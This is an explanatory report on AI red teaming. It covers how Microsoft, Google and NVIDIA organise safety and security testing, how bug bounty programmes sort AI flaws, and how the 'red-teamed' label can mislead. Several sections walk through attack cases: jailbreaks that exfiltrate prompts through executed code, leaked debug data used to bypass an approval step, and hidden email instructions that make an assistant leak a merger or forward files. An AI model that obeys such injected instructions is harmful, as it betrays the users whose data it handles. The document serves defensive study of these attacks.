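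Most of this work was recent. DIGIT, a technology news site, cites a Microsoft figure of 67 operations in 2024. These covered every major model added to the company's Azure OpenAI Service and every new release in its Phi series. Bryan (2024), one of the team's leads, said in the conference talk *AIRT Wrapped* that the team had worked on about 100 systems in the past year and had doubled in size.

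These numbers don't fit together exactly. If the team tested about 100 systems in a single year, that leaves few of the 100-odd products for the earlier years. One operation can cover several products, and Bryan may have counted systems differently from how the company later counted products. All the figures come from Microsoft, including those in news reports. They show that the team grew quickly, but not how thorough its operations were or how many flaws they missed.

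Bryan also contrasted the team's work with conventional red teaming, which is usually "double blind", meaning that the defenders don't know about the exercise and the testers start without inside information. AI red teaming has less mature tools and is generally single blind, presumably because the product team knows that a test is under way.

The team does three types of work, which call for different skills. "Full stack" testing covers everything from the application to the storage and servers under it, and relies on traditional security skills. "Adversarial ML" uses mathematical attacks on machine-learning models. Bryan called the third type "prompt injection", though a security specialist would probably expect that name to mean something else. He described it as centred on responsible AI and open to people with many backgrounds, who try to cause failures by changing the product's inputs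 and examining its outputs.

### One format for attackers and ordinary users

A team that does such varied work needs a common way to record it. Microsoft's framework describes each finding by the system tested, the actor the testers imitated (an attacker or a benign user), the techniques they used, the weakness that made the failure possible and the impact. The table applies the framework to two invented findings about the email assistant.

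| Part of the record | Finding 1 | Finding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System | The email assistant | The email assistant |
| Actor | A fraudster who can only send email | A user whose messages show distress |
| Techniques | Indirect prompt injection | None, because the user only asks for a summary |
| Weakness | The model obeys text in an email, and the application loads outside images | The model's safety training didn't cover signs of distress in a mailbox |
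| Impact | Theft of the mailbox (security) | Dangerous advice (safety) |

The second finding does not fit well in a conventional security report because nobody carried out an attack. Microsoft's format requires only an actor and an impact, so the product team can receive both findings in one report and compare them.

Who can fix a problem usually depends on the weakness. The assistant's developers can stop it from loading images, just as Microsoft's video team could update an old copy of FFmpeg, but only whoever trains the model can improve its safety training. Microsoft's red team makes neither kind of repair. In the January 2025 post, Microsoft described red teaming as a first step, after which other groups measure and manage the risks. It recommended several rounds of testing, measurement and repair, which it called "break-fix cycles".

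The two findings share a format, but the security finding is easier to close. Developers can check in a few minutes that the application no longer loads outside images. It's much harder to establish that the assistant now responds well to people in distress. Bryan called responsible AI harms pervasive and hard to measure, and listed them among the problems for which the team hadn't always found an answer.

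### Attacks that cross from content to security

The best argument for Microsoft's arrangement is that some attacks begin with a trick from safety testing and end in a security breach. Bryan gave the example of a product whose memory feature stored earlier prompts. A classifier checked the product's answers before they left the company's network. The attacker first used a jailbreak and asked the model for its last ten prompts. He then told it to store them in a variable, write code to send the variable to his web address, and report the result of running the code. The last request made the product run the code, which sent him the prompts.

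A safety tester could have found the jailbreak and recorded it as a way to get prohibited text, and a security tester could have noticed that the product ran code with internet access. The combination made the problem severe, and only someone who knew about both weaknesses could see that. The classifier offered little protection because the code sent the stolen prompts out, so they didn't have to appear in an answer.

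In another of Bryan's examples, a product asked for the user's approval before sending a text message. The attacker made deliberately faulty requests in a language that was rare in the model's training data, and the product responded with debugging information about its internal functions. He called those functions, obtained a fixed value from the approval step, and used it to bypass the approval. The product then read data on the device and sent it to him. Testers often use such languages to get around a model's safety training, but here the language helped expose a fault in ordinary software.

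Indirect prompt injection was the team's favourite technique, and Bryan's example of it resembles the finance director's case. An adversary sends an email with a hidden instruction for the victim's AI assistant to search the mailbox for a merger with Contoso, a fictional company. If the assistant finds one, it must end the emails it drafts with the misspelt phrase "Tahnkfully yours". The victim asks for a summary and a reply, doesn't notice the typo and sends the email, which reveals the merger to the adversary.

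This attack would get past many of the defences described so far. The assistant doesn't need permission to send email and doesn't load any external images, because the victim sends the message herself. A judge checking for harmful content would also approve the draft, since a spelling mistake doesn't violate a harm policy. The attack reveals only whether the mailbox mentions a merger, but that could be enough for someone who wants to trade shares on the news.

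### Google's separate teams

In *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a 2023 DEF CON talk, Brunner, Fabian and colleagues described Google's approach as a "team of teams". They kept Fabian and Crisp's distinction between adversarial testing, which mostly looked for violations of a safety policy, and red teaming, which simulated a real attacker.

Which teams took part depended on the product. Brunner and colleagues thought Google's conventional red team might be enough for a machine-learning service that other programs call directly. When Google was developing a model, the conventional team attacked the infrastructure and the supply chain, a machine-learning red team joined the research to anticipate new threats, and adversarial testers worked on the model. A product with a built-in model needed all three teams. For the email assistant, the conventional team might try to steal the mailbox password,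 the machine-learning team might send the fraudster's email, and the adversarial testers might look for abusive summaries.

Google (2025) describes separate teams for the two kinds of work. Its AI Red Team combines security and AI expertise to simulate attackers. Its Content Adversarial Red Team (CART) tests products before launch for weaknesses that could lead to harmful content. In a job advertisement for a CART manager, Google lists harmful content, harmful interactions with agents and "neutrality issues" as the team's subjects, and says that CART works closely with the privacy and security red teams.

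CART has grown quickly, as Microsoft's team did. In February 2025 Google reported that CART had completed more than 150 exercises in total. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), it completed over 350 in 2025 alone, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. Microsoft's team conducted 67 operations in 2024, but neither company explains how much work counts as one exercise or operation, so these figures don't show which team does more.

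Google has since added more groups. A Novel AI Testing team evaluates new types of product, such as advanced agents and a feature that lets Gemini use a user's personal data. Google's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes an internal Gemini team that constantly runs automated attacks on the model, including indirect prompt injection, so both the team that develops the model and the AI Red Team do security testing.

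### How findings pass between Google's teams

*How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) says that Google's AI Red Team begins each exercise with a threat model. To choose realistic methods, the team uses reports from Google's threat intelligence staff, research from Google DeepMind and the results of the Trust and Safety team's content-abuse testing (probably CART's work). For example, if content testers find a persona that makes Gemini ignore its rules, the AI Red Team could hide the same persona in an email and see whether it helps to steal data.

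The AI Red Team's connection with the conventional red team is closer, because they sometimes carry out an attack together. Tampering with a model may first require access to an internal system, so the conventional team can break in and move through the network until the AI specialists can reach the software used to build or run the model. Fabian and Rosenblatt justify this by pointing out that real attackers ignore a company's organisational boundaries and use whichever route is easiest.

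Strict rules limit the testers in these exercises to attacking systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages. The testers create artificial accounts to avoid touching customers' data. They also keep a detailed log, which Google's defenders can use to tell the exercise apart from a real intrusion. Afterwards, the two sides compare the log with what the defenders noticed. Like conventional red team exercises, these test the organisation's response as well as the product.

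The AI Red Team then reports its results to the relevant teams as "attack narratives", which describe what the attacker did from beginning to end. Brunner and colleagues said these narratives connect a security risk to its effect on the business. They also recommended using the planning stage to identify who would fix any problems. If the AI Red Team followed this advice for the email assistant, it would know before the first attack whether to report a weakness to the assistant's developers or to the Gemini team.

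### NVIDIA's mixed team with a security focus

In 2023 NVIDIA described its AI red team as a group of offensive security professionals and data scientists who assess machine-learning systems "from the perspective of information security". The team combined the skills needed to attack software and models, but unlike Microsoft, NVIDIA didn't give its team general responsibility for harmful content.

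The team's publications in autumn 2025 had the same focus. NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page lists posts on attacks against AI coding tools, practical security advice for language models, the stages of an attack on an AI application, and whether the official catalogue of software flaws should include flaws in models. In the last post, the team argued that catalogue entries should be assigned to applications and software frameworks rather than to models.

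A team like this should be good at finding how the fraudster steals the director's email. The danger to a distressed reader is outside its stated perspective, so another group would have to test for it. But a company may test content without writing about it, so publications are an imperfect guide to a team's work.

### What each arrangement gains and loses

A single team has trouble covering every skill. Microsoft's red team needs people who understand servers, model mathematics, child protection, mental health and many languages, and it still lacked some of this expertise after doubling in size. When Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026, it said that many of the most serious failures require specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully replicate. The alliance includes 18 universities on six continents, according to Microsoft's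 *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

Separate teams can specialise more, but they still need outsiders. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from several independent companies, including Apollo Research and Dreadnode. It also pays hackers and runs public competitions, which bring in people whom neither CART nor the AI Red Team employs.

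A single team should find it easier to discover attacks that cross from content to security. At Microsoft, the person who discovers a jailbreak may work alongside someone who knows which tools the product can call. At Google, either the content tester has to recognise that the jailbreak might interest the AI Red Team and report it, or the AI Red Team has to ask. If neither happens, a more serious security consequence could go undiscovered. Google describes joint attacks by its two security teams in some detail, but CART's cooperation with them only in general terms.

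Responsibility for fixes is a problem in either arrangement, because testers don't usually control the product. Microsoft's common format gives developers one place to look, and the company now has separate internal AI requirements for models, platform services and applications, which should help when a finding involves more than one of them. CART works directly with Google's policy and enforcement staff, who can decide whether an output is acceptable. That question comes up constantly in content testing, but a security team has little reason to work closely with such staff.

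Separate teams also protect time for work on harms that don't involve an attacker. Security work is often more urgent, since a flaw that leaks customers' email can require an immediate response, while a biased image generator may seem able to wait. A single team could keep postponing the second kind of work. Safety operations make up a growing share of Microsoft's red teaming, which suggests that this hasn't happened there. Its framework probably helps, because testers must choose an actor for every finding and a benign user is one of the standard choices.

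Even a dedicated content team can focus too much on attackers. In its 2026 report, Google describes red teaming as simulating how "malicious actors" might misuse its systems. The neutrality problems in CART's job advertisement go beyond misuse, since a chatbot can favour a political party without anyone trying to make it. Google's large evaluations against its content policies can cover ordinary requests, but Google says they mainly address known risks, while red teaming also covers unknown ones. If the red team always played an attacker, the evaluations and the red teaming could therefore both miss an unforeseen harm to ordinary users.

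All these advantages and disadvantages are plausible, but the companies' own accounts provide almost no evidence of how large the effects are. Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA choose which operations to describe and have an interest in appearing careful. They don't publish how many flaws each team found, how quickly developers fixed them or how many the teams missed.

Neither Microsoft's nor Google's arrangement has caught every serious flaw. Aim Security discovered EchoLeak in Copilot in January 2025, the same month Microsoft published the lessons from its 100 products, and outside researchers found the calendar flaw in Gemini. These cases can't show which arrangement is better, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar flaws the internal teams had already caught.

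### What PyRIT and garak automate

The teams also share their tools. Microsoft released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, as open-source software in 2024. It helps testers create prompts, run attacks and score the responses, on either models or finished applications. Bryan demonstrated it on Gandalf, a Lakera game in which players try to talk a model into revealing a password.

NVIDIA's garak also sends probes to a model and checks its responses for failures. ActiveFence, which sells AI safeguards and has combined them with NVIDIA's software, says garak probes for problems including prompt injection, data leakage and misinformation. In ActiveFence's setup, another model scores the red team exercises.

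Either kind of work can use this cycle of sending an input and scoring the output. To test the email assistant's safety, a tester could generate thousands of mailboxes and have the judge look for insults in the summaries. To test its security, the tester could put an invented password in each mailbox, add a malicious email and count the summaries that reveal the password. The second test is easier to score, because a text search can find the password, while people may disagree about what counts as an insult.

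Such tools still work better for testing content, because the output they score is the harm itself. In a security test, the output may be only one step in an attack. If the assistant writes a link containing the password, a tool can record that the model obeyed the fraudster, but the text doesn't show whether the application would load the link, a filter would remove it or an approved service would forward the request. To find out, testers need to watch the network or set up a server to receive the stolen data.

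Some security failures don't involve a suspicious output. A program that only sends prompts wouldn't have found the old version of FFmpeg in Microsoft's video application, although an ordinary software scanner could have. Sending prompts would also have missed the leak from the lengths of encrypted tokens, because each answer was normal. Conventional security specialists can choose the right tools for these problems, which is a reason to include them in an AI red team.

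The usual way of scoring automated tests has the same limitation. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* divides responses into two classes, benign and jailbreak, and calculates the attack success rate from the jailbreak responses. A draft that ends with "Tahnkfully yours" would count as benign unless the tester already knew what the phrase meant. To catch this attack, a tool would have to compare the drafts with the adversary's instructions, or with drafts from a mailbox that doesn't mention a merger.

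Standard probes may also have little to do with the product. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* gives the example of a banking chatbot, which testers should examine with questions about banking and finance. It proposes reporting separate success rates for relevant and irrelevant probes, because a single figure could make two very different applications look comparable. It also recommends running the test several times, since the rate from one session may not be reproducible.

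Newer tools cover more of the system. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes RAMPART, which turns a red team's findings into tests that developers can repeat when a product changes. A developer could use it to check that a new version of an assistant hasn't reintroduced an old leak. Microsoft also offers an AI Red Teaming Agent, which speeds up finding and evaluating risks.

Google has built automated attacks on the agent in its Chrome browser. Security researchers write the first attacks, and language models produce variations on them. Google has also built an isolated environment like the online ones agents work in, so testers can see what an agent does over many steps without endangering real websites. It is adding "Buddy Agents", which record what the agent under test does and check whether it follows the rules. This lets testers look for harmful actions as well as harmful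 answers, which addresses part of the weakness of scoring text alone.

Automated tools can now test prompt injection and the behaviour of agents, so the old complaint that they test only content is too broad. But a tool needs suitable inputs, a way to observe what the system does and a definition of failure, and these are hardest to provide for a new attack that combines several weaknesses. A fair comparison would put known content failures and known security flaws into the same product and count how many of each a tool found. If PyRIT or garak found most of the content failures but few of the security flaws, the complaint would still be justified for that product.

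## How bug bounty programmes sort safety reports from security reports

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws that fall within published rules. These rules are good evidence of how a company separates safety from security, because the company has to state in writing which findings it will pay for and which team should receive them. It also has reason to write them carefully, since a careless rule can cost it money or start an argument with someone who expected a reward. But the rules cover only outsiders' reports, and a company may refuse to pay for a kind of flaw that its own staff work on.

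Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all published or revised such rules between October 2025 and May 2026.

### Google's AI programme

Google published its first list of eligible AI flaws in October 2023 and added them to an existing programme for "abuse risks", which are harmful uses of a product's ordinary features. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* give the example of posting enough fake reviews to change a business's rating on Google Maps. A security flaw needs a fix, but an abuse risk usually comes with a feature that Google wants to keep, so Google has to limit how people can exploit that feature.

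In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a single set of rules and reward tables for AI security and abuse, and directed content problems to the feedback button in each product. Google therefore sorts AI reports into security, abuse and content, and pays only for the first two.

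TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists eight categories in Google's programme, labelled S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The letters presumably stand for security and abuse. The categories include changing a victim's account or data, leaking sensitive information, stealing a model's parameters and enabling server-side features without authorisation, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The highest base reward is $20,000, for changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search or Gemini. The same attack on a standard product, such as AI Studio, earns up to $15,000. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in both flagship and standard products, and up to $10,000 in Google's other products.

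Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise a $20,000 base reward to $30,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* mistakenly gives $30,000 as the base reward in its first sentence but later gives the correct figure.

Press accounts also disagree about prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine say that Google excludes it along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, while TechRadar says the programme covers it. The confusion comes from using "prompt injection" for both direct and indirect injection. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* repeats two injections that Google gives as examples of eligible flaws. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

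Under its earlier rules, Google accepted reports of injections that the victim couldn't see and that changed the victim's account or property. It excluded reports of using a product to produce prohibited or false content "in your own session". heise online's *Google* reports that the first rule carried over into the new programme. So a user who gets strange text by typing an injection into their own chat earns nothing, but someone who shows that an email can take over another person's assistant may be paid.

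### OpenAI's two programmes

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March to complement its security programme. The new programme covers attacks in which text from an outsider hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or take another harmful action. It also covers agents that carry out prohibited actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, leaks of information about how its models reason, and ways to evade account bans. Flaws that let users reach data or features beyond their permissions belong in the security programme. Staff from both programmes sort the reports and can transfer them from one programme to the other.

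Putting the hijacked agent under safety is surprising, because a hidden email that leaks a mailbox counts as security under the rules based on intent, impact, protection and level. It was one of only two cases on which all those rules gave the same answer. OpenAI says the new programme is for serious risks that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. A hijacked agent uses permissions its user granted, so the attacker hasn't broken through any access control. This may be why OpenAI doesn't treat it as an ordinary security flaw.

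OpenAI's "safety" programme therefore covers problems similar to those Google calls abuse. It has little to do with safety red teaming, since it excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI won't pay, for example, for rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI also runs private campaigns on particular harms, including biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and invites researchers to apply.

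ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* describes further conditions. An attacker must be able to use the flaw to cause material harm, and OpenAI must be able to address it with a clear set of steps. OpenAI said it aimed to reward bug fixes and could not pay for "requests for general product improvements".

A hijacking must also work at least 50% of the time, which keeps staff from spending time on attacks they can't reproduce. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that when an attack fails, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, someone who tries the attack 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing it fail every time.

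The threshold also excludes some serious attacks. An attack that works only 1% of the time is far below OpenAI's threshold, but it may well succeed for a fraudster who can send hundreds of emails. A researcher whose attack works exactly half the time still has a 38% chance of getting fewer than five successes in ten tries. It would be fairer to state how many attempts count and to consider how easily an attacker could repeat them.

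### Anthropic and Microsoft

In its public bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic limits rewards to flaws in its "infrastructure and code". It excludes problems with a model's content and responses, including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but gives researchers an email address for reporting them.

Anthropic also pays for some jailbreaks through a separate programme that researchers must apply to join. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many different requests. The jailbreak must get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers safeguards and obtain detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. In earlier campaigns, Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks in high-risk areas, then raised the limit to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

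Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000 for flaws in the consumer versions of Copilot, and every report must show an effect on security. Microsoft excludes injections that affect only the attacker, attempts to extract Copilot's hidden instructions, and cases in which the model only appears to run code. It also doesn't pay for content problems, but researchers can report them on the website used for security flaws by selecting "AI derived harm".

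### Hidden text that forwards a user's files

Suppose a finance director's AI assistant can read her files and send email. A fraudster sends her a message containing hidden instructions, and when she asks the assistant for a summary, it forwards her files to him. A researcher reproduces this with test accounts and reports it. Whether the report is treated as a security or a safety issue depends on which company made the assistant.

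At Google, the report should qualify as theft of sensitive data, with a base reward of up to $15,000 if the assistant is a flagship or standard product. At OpenAI, the report belongs in the Safety Bug Bounty, and the attack must work at least half the time. OpenAI gave no reward amounts when it announced the programme.

Microsoft would treat the attack as a security flaw. In its 2024 severity table, Microsoft rates an injection that steals another user's data as Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the victim has to click. The director's request for a summary might count as an interaction, so the rating isn't certain. Microsoft places prompt injection under "inference manipulation", for which the consumer programme pays at most $8,000. The attack might also count as information disclosure, which pays up to $12,000, and Microsoft gives the highest award a report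 qualifies for. The $30,000 rewards are for other kinds of flaw, such as code injection.

The director uses a work account, though, and the consumer programme covers only personal ones. Microsoft ran a programme for the work version of Copilot, including its use in Outlook and OneDrive, from 17 February to 18 March 2026. Only participants in one hacking event could earn its rewards. Others could send reports to Microsoft, which might consider them under another programme.

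Anthropic's policy is unclear here because it doesn't mention prompt injection. If the attack depends on a software fault, such as a way to bypass a required approval, it should count as a flaw in the code. But Anthropic warned in May that it was already working on a general fix for commands that bypass the approval step in Claude Code, its programming agent, and would probably close many new such reports as duplicates. If the assistant instead forwarded the files with a tool it had permission to use, Anthropic could call this a problem with the model's response. But stealing files isn't much like the examples the policy excludes, so a researcher would have to ask Anthropic.

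If the hidden text makes the assistant insult the director instead, the researcher will probably earn nothing, even though the fraudster's email reaches the model in the same way. Microsoft classifies an injection that only influences the output as a "content-related issue". OpenAI excludes policy violations that have no demonstrated safety or abuse impact, which probably leads to the same result. In practice, these companies decide whether to pay mainly by what the attack does to the victim.

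### A jailbreak in the same programmes

Now suppose the researcher reports a role-play that gets a chatbot to answer questions about biological weapons. The table compares this report with the one about the forwarded files.

| Company | Hidden text forwards the user's files | Role-play obtains weapon information |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Eligible, with a base reward of up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products | No reward; report it with the feedback button |
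| OpenAI | Eligible under safety if it works at least half the time | Outside the public programme; may fit a private campaign |
| Anthropic | Unclear unless the software has a fault | Outside the public programme; up to $35,000 in the separate one if it is new and universal |
| Microsoft | A security flaw, paid if the product is in an open programme | No reward; report it as "AI derived harm" |

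It may also be unclear which company is responsible for a jailbreak of Copilot. Microsoft asks researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. If the jailbreak works because of the underlying model, a researcher might follow that instruction, but OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks. Microsoft would still accept the report as a content problem, but neither company would normally pay for it.

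Anthropic nevertheless advertises the highest maximum reward for any of these AI flaws, $35,000 for a jailbreak. Companies seem willing to pay well for jailbreaks if they can choose the participants, the subject and the standard of proof.

### The case for leaving content out

Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks after the first year of AI bounties. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so it's hard to assess the harm. Bounties reward the first person to report a flaw, but staff can't easily decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, and preventing them all may not be feasible.

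The last two reasons are strong objections to paying for every harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues got harmful answers to most of their test prompts from an old model by repeating the prompts. A company that paid for each such answer would be paying people to resubmit the same prompt. It might then train the model to refuse one wording and receive a report using another the next day.

The first reason is weaker because someone who obtains weapon instructions in their own session may use them against other people. Google also excludes answers to harmful questions when the information is already available online, which is a better way to identify jailbreaks that don't matter.

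Some security problems also lack a complete fix, so lacking one doesn't fully separate content problems from security problems. Google's own researchers say that training alone can't solve indirect prompt injection, yet Google pays for reports of injections that steal data. Developers can often block the route through which the data leaves without first making the model reliable. They can rarely block harmful content in a similar way, because the harmful text is the product's answer. A filter can help, but it has to detect the harmful text in all its forms.

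Anthropic deals with duplicates and endless variants by narrowing what it pays for. Participants all work from the same questions, and Anthropic uses a rubric to grade the answers for detail and accuracy. This is possible for biological weapons because experts can agree on which answers would be dangerous. It would be much harder to write such a rubric for hate speech, or to define a universal attack when the problem is bad advice to someone in distress.

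Harm to benign users is difficult to fit into any of these programmes. OpenAI may consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm if it can take discrete steps to fix them, but the requirement for an attacker seems to exclude a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a benign user. Microsoft similarly limits one of its guides for assessing machine-learning flaws to intentional, malicious behaviour. Someone who finds that a model responds badly to distressed users can report it as a content problem, but usually won't be paid.

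### Public catalogues of flaws

After a company fixes a security flaw, it may add the flaw to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each software flaw its own number. Security teams use the numbers to check whether a product they run is affected. The catalogue can include attacks that rely on a model's behaviour, such as EchoLeak, which also has a rating in the US National Vulnerability Database.

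NVIDIA's red team has argued that entries in the catalogue should be for applications and software frameworks, not models. That would work for the forwarded files, since an entry could name the assistant and the change that stopped it from sending them. An entry for the role-play would have to name a model, and there might never be a version that fully resists it. If every wording of the attack needed its own number, the catalogue would also fill up with near-duplicates.

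A company that builds a product on someone else's model needs to know about serious jailbreaks of that model, even if nobody can fix them completely. Lists of attack types provide part of this information. 0DIN, which classifies flaws in generative AI, counts overriding a model's safety mechanisms as a form of prompt injection, with a severity from low to high, and links some of its categories to MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's lists. These lists describe kinds of attack, so a company can't use them to find out whether a particular version of a model is vulnerable.

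### What outside testers can expect

People who find content problems that are excluded from bounties have weaker ways to report them. They can still use a feedback button, which Kotsovinos and Flynn say records the user context and model version that Google's safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour. But someone who has found a serious and repeatable failure may want to know that a person has read the report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its security programme within three business days and to try to keep the researcher informed, but it makes no such promise about jailbreaks sent to its separate email address.

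Legal protection is also less certain for safety reports. Testing a company's product may break its terms of use, so bounty policies often include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Anthropic offers one to people who make a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities under its policy, and decides for itself whether they acted in good faith. In the same policy, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from the programme but invites people to email them, and doesn't specify whether the safe harbour covers the testing needed to find one.

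Google partly addresses this problem. Its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work, which Google says allow journalists, academics and security researchers to report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons. These exceptions are weaker than an explicit promise not to sue. Companies could extend that promise to good-faith testing of content without paying for the results, so the difficulty of pricing jailbreaks is no reason to withhold it.

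The rules on publication also differ. Google asks for time to fix a flaw before researchers disclose it, but says "we buy bugs, not silence". In its security programme, Anthropic supports public disclosure if researchers coordinate the timing, and lets them report similar flaws to other companies. In its jailbreak programme, Anthropic requires a non-disclosure agreement and prohibits participants from revealing any jailbreak without permission, even after the company has resolved it.

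Secrecy makes sense here because a universal jailbreak for biological questions could help someone cause great harm, and the fix may not stop every variation. But the same technique might work on another company's model, and a participant who discovers this would apparently need Anthropic's permission to warn that company, whereas someone who found an ordinary software flaw would not.

Private programmes also exclude people the company doesn't invite, including security researchers. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports over $400,000 in rewards from one invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025, and Kotsovinos and Flynn put all of Google's AI rewards up to that October at just over $430,000. If that total includes the Tokyo rewards, they made up nearly all of it. Uninvited security researchers can still use the public programme, but someone with a serious jailbreak usually has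 only a feedback form or an email address.

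## What goes wrong when one label covers both

Suppose the company that makes the email assistant advertises it as "red-teamed". A hospital's security officer assumes someone has tried to steal emails through it. A school counsellor assumes someone has checked what it writes when a child's messages show distress. The advertisement would be true even if the company had run only one of these tests.

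Critics of the label argue that people who hear that a company red-teamed its product assume it tested for the risks they care about. Since most exercises test for only one kind of risk, these critics say, many of those people feel safer than they should. There is good evidence that exercises are narrow, but much less about what people assume.

### What people take the label to mean

In 2023, CSET warned that organisations define and carry out AI red teaming differently, so a red-teamed model isn't necessarily both safe and secure. It was particularly concerned that a law requiring red teaming without defining it would be "wide open for interpretation". A developer could comply with such a law by running whichever test it preferred.

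Feffer and colleagues made a similar complaint about the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, which mentioned red teaming eight times. Its broad definition didn't specify which risks to test for, who should take part or how to report the results. They also analysed public comments that NIST had invited on the subject, and concluded that talk of red teaming did more to reassure regulators than to offer them a concrete solution. They wrote that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk would "verge on security theater".

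These criticisms concern what officials and companies wrote, which is weak evidence of what readers believed. CSET (2024) provides more direct evidence from conversations with people at the DEF CON hacker conference. Most attendees with a cybersecurity background still associated "red-teaming" with breaking into networks, but the term was coming to mean something else in the conference's AI Village. Two attendees could therefore hear that a company had red-teamed its chatbot and picture different tests.

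People can also agree that red teaming is important while meaning different things by it. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey by Schuett and colleagues in which 98% of respondents from AI labs agreed that labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Some respondents may have had security red teaming in mind, and others safety red teaming of model outputs.

Sellers have little reason to discourage generous interpretations of the label. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* tells security managers that customers want safety reports, that regulators demand governance, and that AI red teaming "delivers all of these outcomes." It also gives prices, from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the full stack. A customer who knows only that a supplier paid for red teaming can't tell which of these services the supplier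 bought.

The label probably misleads some people, but we can't tell from these sources how many. Researchers could survey buyers by showing them the assistant's advertisement and asking what they think the company tested.

### What published tests leave out

The best evidence that exercises are narrow comes from *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, a 2025 review by the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre that the US defence department funds at Carnegie Mellon University. Sinha and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the review, summarise its results.

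All 99 AI papers reported attacks on AI components, but none reported attacks on ordinary software or preparatory steps such as scanning. The 69 cyber papers covered the stages of an engagement better, but none reported attacks on AI.

According to *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a summary of the review by the security company Adversa AI, 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompt attacks. About 1% examined the training data, 5% examined the databases a model retrieves documents from, and none examined the infrastructure that runs the model. Adversa AI also gives a figure of 85% for jailbreaking but doesn't explain how it relates to the 93 papers, so these second-hand numbers are best treated as approximate.

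The complete separation may partly reflect how the reviewers sorted the papers. If a conventional red team had attacked a chatbot and published the results, a reviewer might well have put the paper in the AI group. The cyber group is also fairly small, with 69 papers. Even if those were a random sample, finding no attack on AI among them would be compatible with up to about 4% of all such papers describing one.

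Published papers also cover only part of red teaming practice, because companies keep most results private. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found an outdated video program by scanning a product's services, which is the kind of work missing from the AI papers.

*Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of 129 papers on red teaming generative models, gives some support to the SEI's finding. It reports that earlier surveys often overlooked the safety of applications built on language models or covered it only briefly. However, it can't show how common prompt attacks are in the literature, because they were its chosen topic.

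### What has changed since 2024

An earlier account by Feffer and colleagues draws on company practice as well as research. They examined six exercises, all on products that responded to people in text: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the several models tested at DEF CON in 2023.

The exercises had little else in common. Some had a single round, while in others the organisers used the first results to choose what to examine next. Some organisers gave testers a specific subject, such as risks to national security, but more asked for "harmful" behaviour in general. They hoped a vague instruction would produce a wide variety of attacks, but it didn't always. Only three of the six exercises led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour.

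Testing has since expanded beyond what models write to include agents, and the largest developers publish results on both harmful answers and resistance to attack.

A single exercise is still usually narrow, but that isn't always a problem. Google has separate teams for content and security, so each exercise may cover one kind of risk while the company covers both. The critics' argument is strongest against a company that runs one exercise and advertises it without describing it. Such a company is more likely to be a small firm than Google because, as CSET pointed out in 2023, not every AI company has the money or security staff of the largest ones.

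The people who do red teaming also define it differently. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, found that participants at firms hired to test other companies' systems described red teaming as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks. Several other participants emphasised finding harmful content before the public does. A company could therefore order "AI red teaming" and receive something other than what it had in mind. The study included too few interviews to show how common each view is.

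### The DEF CON exercises of 2023 and 2024

In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public red teaming competition at DEF CON. According to CSET, thousands of attendees signed up to test eight language models from various companies. One challenge was to make a model confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, and another was to make it reveal a fake credit card number.

Revealing a card number would be a security failure in a real product, but participants tried to get one the same way they tried to get the maths error, by typing prompts. They didn't try to break into the servers, steal a model or tamper with its training data. Many people at DEF CON know how to attack computer systems, but the competition didn't require that knowledge.

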